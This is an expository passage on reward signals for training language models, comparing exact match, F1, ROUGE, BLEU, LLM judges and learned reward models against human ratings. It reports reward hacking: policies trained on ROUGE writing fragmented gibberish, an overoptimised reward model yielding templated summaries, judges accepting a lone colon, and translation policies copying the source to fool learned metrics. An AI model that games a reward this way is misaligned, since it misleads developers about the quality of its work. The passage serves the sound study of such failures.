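Exact match errs mostly through false negatives, rejecting correct answers whose form differs from the reference. A policy can often learn the expected form, as in Egashira and colleagues' experiment. If the references follow no consistent style, it can't, and the signal is weaker but seldom rewards wrong answers. False positives still occur if a reference is wrong, or if the policy reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning when the developer also wants the reasoning to be sound.

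F1 can score correct answers too low and wrong answers too high, and an average error rate can hide this. Across the four answers to the space question, correct responses average 0.73 and wrong ones 0.33, yet F1 still scores the wrong date above the correct sentence. F1 also gives near misses partial credit, somewhat like the checker that accepted numbers within 10% of the truth. That checker gave near misses full marks, though, while F1 still scores an exact answer higher.

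Model-based judges tend to err by accepting wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on the MATH-500 mathematics problems in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while an LLM judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. J is therefore 0.90 for the checker and 0.50 for the judge. Some of the judge errors in the survey depend on wording that a policy could easily produce. In one case, judges approved a response consisting of a single colon. Not all model-based judges are this lenient. One reward model for mathematics accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

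The theory gives no general reason to prefer judges, because a judge is also a proxy. Goodhart's law and Skalse and colleagues' theorem apply to it as much as to F1, and its high agreement with people on ordinary outputs can weaken under optimisation. Whether a judge or a rule works better as a reward depends on the task. Gupta and Joshi report that rules recognise only 35% to 58% of correct answers to general-science questions, so the rules' J can be no higher than 0.58. A judge with a J of 0.50 could do about as well on those questions, provided that the policy doesn't find a wording that the judge always accepts.

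## Studies of fixed outputs: how often metrics and judges agree with people

Researchers usually estimate a scorer's error rates with an agreement study, which compares its scores with human ratings of the same outputs. No model is trained on the scores during the study, so the outputs stay fixed.

Studies report agreement using several statistics. Pearson's r measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, and Spearman's ρ does the same for ranks. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders, so a τ of 0.5 means the rankings agree on three pairs in four. Cohen's κ measures agreement between verdicts beyond what chance would produce. All four are 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for none. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) points out that validation studies also differ in their tasks, datasets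 and quality of human ratings, so it is much safer to compare results within a study than between studies.

### Question answering

In *Evaluating Question Answering Evaluation*, Chen, Stanovsky and colleagues (2019) collected human ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, of 1,300 model answers from three datasets, leaving out answers that matched the reference exactly. ROUGE-L's correlation with these ratings (ρ) was 0.71 on NarrativeQA, which asks about the plots of books and films, but 0.57 on a set of commonsense questions whose answers often share no words with the passage. F1, which they tested only on questions about cause and effect, reached 0.59. BERTScore, an early model-based metric that compares words by their meaning in context, agreed with people less than the best word-overlap metric did on all three datasets.

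Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, showed raters a SQuAD question, its passage, the reference answer and a system's answer that didn't match the reference. Raters decided whether the system's answer could replace the reference without losing important information or adding anything misleading, and judged that it could in 55% of 23,260 ratings. The team then trained BEM, a small classifier for comparing answers, on about 9,000 of these judgements.

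This test contains only pairs that exact match rejects, so exact match's accuracy of 54.7% is the share of pairs that people also rejected. F1 reached 76.0% with a cutoff of 0.5 and 82.9% with a cutoff tuned on training data. BEM reached 89.7%, close to the 92% rate at which two raters of the same example agreed.

They also found that among answers with any overlap with the reference, the ratio of acceptable to unacceptable answers was similar at low and high F1. If F1 were the reward, GRPO would give answers scoring 0.3 and 0.6 different advantages, even though the two are about equally likely to be acceptable.

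In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) tested how well metrics rank twelve systems on 301 questions from Natural Questions, a standard test of factual knowledge. Two people judged all 1,490 distinct answers with the help of a search engine, and a third settled their 202 disagreements. Without examples in its prompt, InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model, scored 12.6% by exact match and 71.4% by human judgment. With examples, it ranked first of the twelve by human judgment and second to last by exact match.

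How well word matching ranks systems can depend on the dataset. In *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023), it gave all five systems the wrong rank on Natural Questions but ranked the same five exactly as people did on TriviaQA.

*LLM-as-a-Judge* (Ho, Boudin and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with newer models. Eight open models answered questions about passages from four datasets, and two of the researchers marked 1,288 of the answers. Three LLM judges saw the passage, the question, the reference answer and the model's answer. The marks from the best judge, Qwen 2.5 72B, had an average correlation (r) of 0.85 with the human marks, and those from the smallest, Mistral 7B, had 0.65.

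| Outputs that people rated | Measure of agreement | EM | F1 | Model-based judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,831 answer pairs from SQuAD (2022) | Accuracy | 54.7% | 76.0% | 89.7% (BEM) |
| Answers of 12 systems to 301 questions (2023) | τ between rankings of systems | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.75 (InstructGPT) |
| 1,288 answers about passages (2025) | r | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.85 (Qwen 2.5 72B) |

For yes-or-no verdicts, r equals Youden's J when the judge and the people accept the same share of answers. If that roughly held here and the errors stayed random, a policy would learn from this judge about 85% as fast as from a perfect one. Other judges do about as well. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 LLM judges on 1,994 items with three human annotations each. Thirty-six judges reached an r of at least 0.80, and 27 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

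### What the disagreements consist of

Kamalloo and colleagues sorted the 493 correct answers that exact match had rejected by the reason for the rejection. About half (50.3%) meant the same as the reference but were worded differently, or were longer or shorter. Another 20.6% answered questions with many possible answers. For example, one question asked for an example of a government monopoly, and its references didn't include the United States Postal Service. Another 15.0% gave a date or place more or less precisely than the reference. Most of the rest were rejected because the question was ambiguous or the reference was wrong.

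The table takes examples from all four studies, with F1 computed on SQuAD-normalised words:

| Cause | Reference | Response | Correct? | EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | drug dealers | two men | yes | 0 | 0 |
| Incomplete reference list | Peking | Jicheng | yes | 0 | 0 |
| Extra detail | EPA | Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | yes | 0 | 0.40 |
| Different precision | 1960 | July 4, 1960 | yes | 0 | 0.50 |
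| Wrong reference | K'iche' | Mestizos | yes | 0 | 0 |
| Lost qualifier | infrequent rain | rain | no | 0 | 0.67 |
| Near miss | tip B | tip A | no | 0 | 0.67 |

Paraphrases and missing references make both metrics less accurate. Extra detail affects exact match more than F1, which still gives partial credit. Near misses and lost qualifiers affect only F1. In the last row, normalisation increases F1's error. Without it, "tip A" would score 0.5, but normalisation deletes the "A" as an article, which removes the only wrong word and raises the score to 0.67.

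More reference answers help with the second row by bringing F1 closer to human judgments. Bulian and colleagues found that Luke, a leading SQuAD system, scored 87.3% on F1 with one reference per question and 95.0% with all of them (three on average). Human raters judged 96.8% of its answers correct.

Wrong references mislead both judges and fixed metrics. In the sample that Kamalloo and colleagues sorted, InstructGPT accepted 344 of the 493 answers and GPT-4 accepted 356. The judges corrected most of the failures that had other causes, but on faulty data they did about as badly as exact match. Ho and colleagues began with 200 questions and discarded 39 because the reference was wrong, so their r of 0.85 was measured with clean references. Wrong references at that rate in a training set would mislead the same judge on nearly one question in five.

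### Summarisation

Summaries have no single right answer, so people rate them on several qualities. Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, collected summaries of 100 news articles from 16 systems. Three experts and five crowd workers rated each one from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The researchers then ranked the systems by each metric, using 11 references per article, and compared the rankings with the experts'. These are the values of τ, along with two crude measures that need no reference:

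| Score | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| BLEU | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Length of summary | −0.03 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Length of passages copied from the article | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.29 |

ROUGE-1's 0.25 for coherence means that it ranked about 62% of the pairs of systems in the same order as the experts, compared with the 50% expected by chance. For consistency, the length of copied passages was a better guide than any of the four metrics, presumably because a sentence copied from the article is rarely false. Copied length would be a very poor reward, though, for the same reason as ROUGE recall without a length limit.

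The reference summaries were also a weak standard. Experts gave the dataset's original references 3.26 for coherence, but gave 4.16 to the first three sentences of the article. The experts' agreement (Krippendorff's α, another measure that is 1 when raters agree perfectly) rose from 0.41 to 0.71 only after a second round in which they could see each other's scores. The crowd workers' average ratings had almost no correlation with the experts'.

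*References Matter* (2025) measured how much metric scores depend on the choice of reference. When its researchers scored human summaries of the same article against each other, ROUGE-1 varied by about 35 points out of 100 between the best and worst, compared with a range of under 20 points across systems' outputs. When ROUGE or BLEU used a single reference, the system rankings produced with different references agreed only weakly or moderately. The researchers also collected human ratings of summaries written by four recent language models across 12 genres. For individual summaries, the metrics' correlation with these ratings ranged from weak to none, and was generally lower than for older systems' output. This fits earlier evidence that ROUGE agrees less with people as summaries improve.

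LLM judges agree with people more than conventional metrics do on language quality. *LLM-ReSum* (2026) compared 14 metrics on seven datasets, and an LLM judge of fluency correlated with human fluency ratings at τ = 0.76 on SummEval's data. However, conventional metrics designed to check facts were competitive with LLM judges on factual accuracy in news summaries. Plain word overlap is occasionally useful for measuring factual accuracy too. In *Agent-as-Judge for Factual Summarization of Long Narratives* (2025), ROUGE tracked people's ratings of factual accuracy more closely than BERTScore did, which the paper attributes to the names and places that recur in a long story.

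### Length, position and self-preference

Judges also disagree with people in ways that a policy might learn to exploit, for example on long answers. In the 2023 study, people rejected 86 of the answers that InstructGPT wrote without examples, and 47 of these contained claims that the annotators could not support. InstructGPT as judge accepted 30 of those 47, so its false-positive rate on this policy was at least 35%. GPT-4 wrongly accepted 9 of the 86, or about 10%.

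Ho and colleagues found something similar in their newer study. The judge and human annotators agreed almost perfectly on numbers and dates, but r was only 0.35 for questions about people's jobs. When asked which profession two film-makers shared, a model answered "Actor, screenwriter, film director, film producer and singer". The reference answer was "actor". The judge accepted the list, but the human annotator didn't. Both studies provide evidence that judges accept answers with surplus claims, but neither varied length while keeping the content the same, so they don't establish that judges favour length itself.

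Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested whether the order in which two responses appear affects the verdicts of current models. They took 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for one of two anonymous responses, and had five judges compare each pair in both orders. Reversing the order changed the verdict in 11% of cases for the most consistent judge, Claude Opus 5.5, and in 21% for the least consistent, GPT-6 Luna. A developer can cancel most of this effect by running the judge in both orders and counting contradictory verdicts as ties, which doubles the cost.

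In the same experiment, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite favoured their own company's systems more than the voters did. But Claude Haiku 4.5 marked its own company's systems down, and GPT-6 Luna strongly favoured Anthropic's over OpenAI's. Ho and colleagues found very little self-preference when judges had a reference. They counted the answers that a model accepted from itself but six other judges all rejected. These made up 5.8% of the answers that failed exact match for Llama 3.1 8B, and under 1% for three other models. A reference leaves less room for a judge's own preferences, so the problem is probably more serious for open-ended writing.

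A judge can disagree with a person's vote without being wrong. In the Arena data, agreement between judges and individual votes was low, with a median κ of 0.22, but each comparison had only a single user's vote. Han and Kim cite an analysis by the Arena's own team in which, when twelve judges all made the same choice, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. Their data can't distinguish a bias shared by all the judges from an unusual choice by the voter.

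### Ranking systems and ranking responses

Many of these figures describe how well a scorer ranks whole systems, while training needs it to rank several responses to one prompt. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) sets out the two calculations. Let X and Y be tables of scores from a metric and from people, with a row for each of n prompts and a column for each system, and let C be any correlation:

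system-level agreement = C(column averages of X, column averages of Y)

response-level agreement = (1/n) Σ C(row i of X, row i of Y)

Averaging over prompts reduces a metric's random error when comparing two systems, but this doesn't help when comparing two responses to a single prompt. Suppose one system's responses are better than another's by 0.2 points on every prompt, and a metric adds an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 point to each score. On a single prompt, the metric scores the better response higher only 56% of the time. The better system has the higher average score 92% of the time over 100 prompts, and almost always over 1,000.

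In the Arena data, Claude Haiku 4.5's κ with individual votes was just 0.27, but averaging its verdicts produced a ranking of the nine systems that had a τ of 0.89 with the voters' ranking. Averaging can't remove a consistent bias, though. GPT-6 Luna's ranking had a τ of 0.17, and on 16 of 23 pairs of systems it did not settle on the voters' favourite at any sample size tested, up to 100 verdicts.

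Pooling all responses into one correlation can also mislead. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100 and compared the scores with the dataset's quality labels. The correlation (r) was 0.47 across all responses, but 0.27 within prompts, after subtracting each prompt's average. Picking the response the judge scored highest for each prompt gave only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have given.

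The gap arises because some prompts get better responses than others from every model, and the judge can see that. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. The overall correlation is therefore a weighted sum of a correlation between prompts and one within them:

0.47 ≈ 0.53 × √(0.74 × 0.81) + 0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19) ≈ 0.41 + 0.06

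Only 0.06 of the 0.47 correlation comes from distinguishing between responses to the same prompt. The other 0.41 comes from differences between prompts, which GRPO removes by subtracting the group's mean reward. A policy would therefore learn nothing from a judge that identified hard prompts but ranked the responses to each one at random, even though that judge would still show a respectable correlation of 0.41.

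Ties caused much of the problem. The judge used only about 20 different scores and gave two responses to the same prompt the same score 67% of the time. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports the same pattern in 12 other judges. On a ten-point scale, the responses that people or models preferred often scored above 8, and the rejected ones scored only slightly lower. On 7,000 pairs, Landesberg found that asking the judge to compare two responses directly cut ties from 60% to 4% and raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61%. The judge had often been able to tell the responses apart, but the difference was lost when scores were rounded.

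### Agreement when the policy changes

A scorer's agreement with people also depends on which model wrote the outputs, and reinforcement learning changes that model. In the 2023 question-answering data, DPR, a system that copies its answers out of retrieved passages, got 45.9% on exact match and 58.8% from people, so exact match marked 78% of its correct answers as correct. With the same questions and references, the figure was only 18% for InstructGPT, prompted without examples, because it wrote its answers in sentences.

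Training on exact match would push a policy back towards short answers that the metric can score correctly, so the metric's agreement with people could improve during training. Training on a judge that accepts unsupported detail could reduce agreement, because the policy would not be penalised for adding such detail.

A judge's agreement with people can also depend on who wrote the text. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025), Gemini 2.0 Flash rated the overall quality of dialogue responses. Its ratings had a correlation (r) with human ratings of 0.63 for human-written responses and zero for model-written ones. Putting more examples in the judge's prompt and choosing them at random raised the correlation for model-written responses to 0.66. Testing the judge only on human-written responses would not have shown that its prompt needed these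 changes.

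## Training on ROUGE and BLEU: human ratings in summarisation and translation

Between 2016 and 2020, several research groups trained models to increase text overlap, as measured by ROUGE or BLEU, and then asked people to rate the outputs. These experiments show how training on a score changes what a model writes, which a study of fixed outputs can't. The models are long obsolete, but the experiments compare the scores directly with human ratings.

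### Google's translation system

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes a model that Google built for its public translation service. The developers first trained it on reference translations with the ordinary word-level loss, then refined it with reinforcement learning. Since BLEU works poorly on single sentences, they used a substitute called GLEU as the reward. It counts all runs of one to four words in the response and in the reference, and takes the smaller of two ratios:

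GLEU = min(matches / n-grams in the response, matches / n-grams in the reference)

GLEU penalises both padding and omission, and unlike BLEU it doesn't fall to zero when no four-word sequence matches. It still measures wording, so on the space question it gives 0.5 to both "28 April 2001" and the wrong date, but 0.09 to the correct sentence.

The model sampled 15 translations of each sentence, and their average GLEU was the baseline. The developers kept the ordinary loss in the objective with a weight of 0.017 and ended training when BLEU on held-out sentences stopped rising. BLEU improved, but according to *Google’s Neural Machine Translation System*, human evaluation did not show a gain.

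A likely reason is that a model can raise its BLEU score by learning the usual wording of the translators behind its training data, without translating better. The refinement was also mild, which may be why Google's developers reported a BLEU gain that people didn't notice, rather than worse translations.

### ROUGE as the reward

Results were worse in summarisation. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained a recurrent network to summarise news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. They compared the ordinary loss, reinforcement learning on ROUGE-L, and a weighted sum of the two. In the reinforcement learning runs, the model wrote one summary by sampling and another by choosing the most likely word at each step, and the difference between their ROUGE-L scores was the advantage.

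Crowd workers then rated summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 10 for readability and relevance, without knowing which model had written them. Each summary had five raters. Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019), in *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*, later ran a similar experiment with a different network, 50 articles and three raters:

| Experiment | Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
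|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulus and colleagues | Ordinary loss | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Paulus and colleagues | ROUGE-L only | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Paulus and colleagues | Both | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |
| Scialom and colleagues | Ordinary loss | 42.24 | 17.78 | 37.44 | 7.07 | 5.82 |
| Scialom and colleagues | ROUGE-L added | 45.62 | 16.30 | 41.60 | 2.14 | 5.48 |

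In both experiments, the model with the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores produced the least readable summaries. One example from Paulus and colleagues is about a Formula One race that Jenson Button failed to start. The summary from the model trained only on ROUGE-L opens with two clear sentences, but its ending includes "In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." It also credits Button with out-qualifying someone and finishing ahead of Nico Rosberg, whereas in the reference summary Lewis Hamilton did both. The ROUGE-L model's summary has a ROUGE-1 score of 50.00, compared with 41.58 for the one from the model trained with the ordinary loss.

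The arithmetic of ROUGE-L explains the fragments. If L is the length of the longest common subsequence, m the length of the response and n the length of the reference, the F1 form of ROUGE-L is

F1 = 2L / (m + n)

Suppose the policy adds one more word, which has a probability q of extending the match. The expected score becomes 2(L + q) / (m + n + 1), and this is higher than before whenever

q > F1 / 2

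At a ROUGE-L of 0.39, adding a word raises the expected score if the word has more than about a one-in-five chance of extending the match. Common words can pass that threshold even if they don't form a sentence. For example, the reference for the Button article contains "in", "and", "the" and "race".

The threshold is even lower for ROUGE-2. At a score of 0.16, adding a word pair raises the expected score if the pair has more than an 8% chance of matching the reference. When Paulus and colleagues tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries nearly always ran to the maximum length and often ended mid-sentence.

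Adding the ordinary loss solved the problem in the 2017 experiment. That loss keeps raising the probability of the well-formed sentences in the references, which makes stray fragments less likely. The combined model got the best human ratings, although its ROUGE-L of 36.90 was more than two points below the maximum. Scialom and colleagues also kept the ordinary loss in all their reinforcement learning runs, but readability still collapsed when the reward was ROUGE-L. The summaries often began sensibly but became meaningless as they went on. ROUGE-2 fell by 1.5 points in that run, which was a sign of the problem available without human raters.

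### Rewards fitted to human ratings

If ROUGE is a poor reward because it matches human ratings only weakly, a score that matches them better should train a better model. Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, using existing ratings of 2,500 summaries. These were summaries of 500 news articles, four by machines and one by a human for each article, and five crowd workers had rated each summary.

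For individual summaries, the correlation (ρ) with human ratings was between 0.26 and 0.29 for ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L, and similar for BLEU, at 0.31. The team also checked how well each metric found the best summaries, since training reinforces those. They called a summary good if its average rating was at least 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1 and it ranked in the top two for its article. Only 39% of the summaries that ROUGE-L marked as good met this standard.

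Böhm and colleagues then trained a small network on top of BERT, a pretrained language model, to predict which of two summaries people had rated higher. The network took the article and a summary as input, without a reference summary. On held-out articles, its correlation with the human ratings was 0.51, and 56% of the summaries it marked as good were also good according to those ratings.

They used this learned reward to retrain an existing summariser, which picks sentences from the article and then rewrites them. Three people rated the results on 20 articles, on a scale from 1 to 3:

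| Reward | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Average rating | Articles on which it was rated higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 40.9 | 38.5 | 1.75 | 15% |
| Learned from ratings | 39.2 | 37.5 | 2.20 | 75% |

Twenty articles is a small sample, but the difference is statistically significant (p = 0.006). Redundancy explains part of the difference, since six of the 20 summaries from the ROUGE-trained system contained redundant sentences, compared with two from the other system. Neither reward could fix errors introduced in the rewriting step, because reinforcement learning changed only the choice of sentences. In one case, the article reported that the boxer Manny Pacquiao had promised to be on time, but the summary attributed the promise to Floyd Mayweather.

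In a second comparison, five raters scored summaries of 30 articles from three systems that only extract sentences. The order by human rating was the reverse of the order by ROUGE. The system trained on the learned reward was rated 2.52 and had a ROUGE-1 of 39.6, while the two trained on ROUGE were rated 2.27 and 1.66 and had ROUGE-1 scores of 40.0 and 41.5, respectively. However, the systems differed in more than their rewards, and the team had given its own system a hand-set bonus for choosing any of an article's first three sentences.

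Scialom and colleagues based their alternative on question answering. They hid a name in a sentence from the article and had a question-answering model fill the gap using only the summary. They scored the summary in two ways: by the token F1 between the model's answers and the hidden names, and by the probability the model gave to the right name. The probability score correlated at 0.33 with readability and 0.31 with relevance in the 2017 ratings, compared with 0.13 and 0.18 for ROUGE-L.

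Their reward added ROUGE-L to the two question-answering scores, with weights fitted to those human ratings. Training on it raised relevance from 5.82 to 6.21 and left readability almost unchanged at 6.96. With equal weights, which made ROUGE-L count for more, readability fell to 5.94. The fitted formula was a much better reward than ROUGE-L alone, but it gives these two models practically the same average score, 136.4, although people rated the second a full point less readable.

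### Learning a reward from comparisons

At OpenAI, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) took the same idea much further with larger models in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They used 123,169 Reddit posts, each with a summary of 24 to 48 tokens written by the poster. Paid labellers read a post and two summaries and chose the better one. The released dataset contains 64,832 such comparisons. On a subset, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%).

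The reward model is a language model with an extra output that gives a summary y of a post x a single number r(x, y). For each comparison, training minimises

loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred summary) − r(x, other summary))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference into a predicted probability that people prefer the first summary. A difference of 0 predicts 50% and a difference of 1 predicts 73%. Only differences matter, so the team shifted the scale to give the authors' own summaries an average of 0.

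They then trained a policy with PPO, a predecessor of GRPO that uses a second network to predict rewards. The policy started from the model already trained in the ordinary way on the authors' summaries, with a KL penalty for moving away from that model (β = 0.05 in the main runs). Stiennon and colleagues note that the penalty also keeps the policy from producing only one kind of summary. The penalty is fairly weak at this setting. Making a summary 1,000 times more likely lowers the reward by 0.05 × log(1,000) = 0.35, which is offset if the reward model predicts that people would prefer the new summary 59% of the time.

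People preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the original writers' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger with only ordinary training, the figure was 43%. A 6.7-billion-parameter policy reached about 70%, though its ROUGE score was slightly lower than that of the same-sized model before reinforcement learning.

### How ROUGE and the reward model compare

The team checked how often each score picked the same summary as a labeller. Both summaries in each pair came from the same model, so a score got no credit for recognising which model was better:

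| Model that wrote both summaries | ROUGE | Length | Reward model (6.7B) | Another labeller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, ordinary training | 57.7% | 54.4% | 70.8% | 68.6% |
| 6.7B, ordinary training | 56.9% | 56.9% | 69.7% | 70.8% |
| 6.7B, trained on the reward model | 49.9% | 55.8% | 62.3% | 60.4% |

On pairs of summaries from the improved model, ROUGE predicted labellers' preferences no better than chance, and choosing the longer summary was more accurate. These pairs were harder to judge, since labellers also agreed less with each other, but the reward model's accuracy stayed well above chance.

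ROUGE probably fails here because the model's summaries had become better than the author's reference summaries. Resembling the reference is a sign of quality while the model's summaries are worse, but greater resemblance is no longer an improvement once people prefer the model's summaries about 70% of the time.

The reward model has an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on choices made by the same pool of labellers it is tested against. The researchers' own choices are a partly independent check. On the summaries in the first row, the reward model matched the researchers' choices 78.0% of the time, and ROUGE matched them 59.1% of the time.

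Best-of-N selection compared ROUGE and reward models under the same optimisation method. The 1.3B model with ordinary training wrote N summaries of each post, with N up to 2,048, and either ROUGE or one of three reward models selected one. The share of selected summaries that people preferred to the post author's own peaked at a smaller N with ROUGE than with any of the reward models, and the peak was substantially lower. ROUGE did worse even though it scored each summary against the post author's own, which the reward models were not given.

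The reference summary itself gets the highest possible ROUGE score, so a model that optimised ROUGE perfectly would copy the reference and win half of its comparisons with it. A learned reward does not impose this limit, because it can score other summaries above the reference.

### What happened when the reward model was pushed too far

Optimising too far against a learned reward can also make summaries worse. Stiennon and colleagues trained a range of policies against an earlier 1.3B reward model, using progressively weaker KL penalties. At first, people liked the summaries more. With further optimisation, the reward model predicted continued improvement while people's preference for the summaries fell, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with people's choices.

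A policy with a KL divergence of about 250, compared with 14 to 18 for the final policies, produces bizarre summaries. For a post by a 28-year-old man who wants to learn gymnastics, the summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". Most of the others follow the same template, in which somebody stubbornly does something despite a "reasonable compromise offer???" and the summary ends with a plea for help. The summaries still convey the rough gist of each post.

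This is Manheim and Garrabrant's extremal case. The reward model was trained on summaries written by ordinary models and lightly optimised policies. None of them looked like this, so its scores for such text were extrapolations. Well over half of the posts came from forums about relationships, where people usually want advice, so a good summary often included a request for it, which may explain the pleas in particular. When the team appended "What should I do?" to summaries from a forum for embarrassing stories, where nobody is asking for advice, the final 1.3B reward model scored the altered version higher about two-thirds of the time, while the 6.7B model did so only a quarter of the time.

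The reward models also favoured longer summaries. Labellers had edited some summaries to improve them. When the edit shortened the summary, other labellers preferred the edited version 76% of the time, but the 6.7B reward model scored it higher only 63% to 66% of the time (the paper's text and appendix differ slightly). When the edit lengthened the summary, the labellers and the reward model both favoured the edited version 89% of the time.

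Unlike ROUGE, a reward model can be retrained on its failures. The team collected over 8,000 comparisons between summaries from policies trained on the earlier reward model, and added them to the final reward model's training data. Labelling the whole training set took thousands of hours. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* later measured the same rise and fall in quality systematically.

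### Weak models, poor references and length

Training on ROUGE-L, rather than a weak underlying model, made the summaries from Scialom and colleagues' network less readable. Before reinforcement learning, its summaries were rated 7.07 for readability, close to the 7.27 for human-written ones. ROUGE scores also matched people's judgements less closely as models improved, whereas the match should have become closer if weak models were the problem.

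The objection is stronger as a warning against generalising from the gibberish. Neither of the experiments in which training on ROUGE produced gibberish used a KL penalty, and the OpenAI team got gibberish from a learned reward when they weakened the KL penalty. The amount of optimisation therefore matters as well as the choice of score. None of these groups trained a large pretrained model on ROUGE with a KL penalty, and Chang and colleagues' later success with BLEU as a reward for modern models suggests that doing so might have produced much more readable text.

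The references are another possible cause. Most summarisation datasets have only one per article, and more would help unless they all shared a flaw. Stiennon and colleagues found that labellers rated the first three sentences of CNN and Daily Mail articles 6.23 out of 7, and the reference summaries 5.54. They examined the 20 cases, out of 143, with the largest gaps. Thirteen of those references omitted a key point, often because the writer assumed that readers had seen the headline, and ten included information that wasn't in the article. Training a policy on ROUGE with such references rewards it for making the same omissions and for adding unsupported facts.

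Translation has a similar problem. *APE at Scale and its Implications on MT Evaluation Biases* (2019) describes a model that rewrites machine translations. It learned to correct typical machine errors by training on ordinary text that had been translated into English and back. People judged the rewritten translations better in every case, for English into German, French and Romanian, but BLEU fell on test sets whose references were translations of original English text. Human translators often keep traces of the source language's phrasing, so a more natural translation can have less in common with theirs. Extra references from translators with the same habit would not remove this bias.

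Length is the most serious confounder for the learned rewards, since people may simply like longer summaries. Stiennon and colleagues estimated its effect with a regression that predicts people's choices from which two models are compared and the ratio of their summaries' lengths. With length held equal, people still preferred the 6.7B policy's summaries to the post authors' own about 65% of the time, five percentage points less than without this adjustment. Length explained about a third of that policy's advantage over the same-sized model with ordinary training. Length is unlikely to explain the result of the 20-article comparison by Böhm and colleagues, because they stopped the system with the learned reward at 1.2 times the reference length, about the length of the ROUGE-trained system's summaries.

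### Learned translation metrics as rewards

Translation researchers have since largely replaced BLEU with learned metrics, the best known of which is COMET (2020). As *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) explains, COMET encodes the source text, the translation and the reference with a pretrained multilingual model, then predicts the score a human rater would give. Its scores have agreed with human ratings more closely than BLEU's across many language pairs. Variants such as CometKiwi need no reference.

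These metrics are effectively reward models, and they perform well for their size. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) tested whether the three-year-old CometKiwi, which has 550 million parameters, could pick the translation that people rated higher from difficult pairs. CometKiwi matched the two best general-purpose models, both far larger, on German and beat them on Chinese.

Developers now train on such metrics directly. *MT-R1-Zero* (2025) describes three alternative rewards for a translation model: BLEU, CometKiwi, and the sum of the two. The *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025) describes how Tencent's developers combined a version of COMET with an LLM judge's assessment to train their Hunyuan translation models. They worried that the learned metric would miss specialist terms, so they added a reward for the share of key terms that the translation and the reference have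 in common, which reintroduces a form of word overlap. They also observed that models tend to write repetitive text late in training.

Learned metrics have weaknesses that BLEU doesn't. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, examined two of them, MetricX and xCOMET, without references. MetricX scores run from −25 to 0, with 0 the best. In one example the task was to translate an English sentence about USA Gymnastics into Chinese:

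| Output | MetricX score |
|---|---|
| Chinese translation, written out twice | −2.91 |
| Translation into Korean | −2.36 |
| English paraphrase, not translated at all | −3.08 |
| Chinese translation with an invented clause | −2.05 |

The output with the invented clause scored highest, and the Korean output beat the repeated Chinese one on both metrics. BLEU would score the Korean and English outputs close to zero, because they share hardly any words with a Chinese reference. The learned metrics compare meaning across languages, and their input doesn't specify which language the user asked for. Training on these scores made the errors more common. In some language pairs the policy learned to repeat the source sentence, which the metric scores as a perfect translation.

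Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding rules. If a language detector finds that the output is in the wrong language, the reward is −25. Otherwise it is

reward = MetricX score + 20 × alignment F1

The F1 here is the harmonic mean of the share of output words that correspond to a source word and the share of source words that correspond to an output word. An embedding model, which represents words as vectors, matches the words by meaning. Invented text lowers the first share and omissions lower the second. The new term also had a weakness, because a word copied from the source aligns perfectly with itself. The researchers therefore added a tool that finds passages in another language and masks them before scoring.

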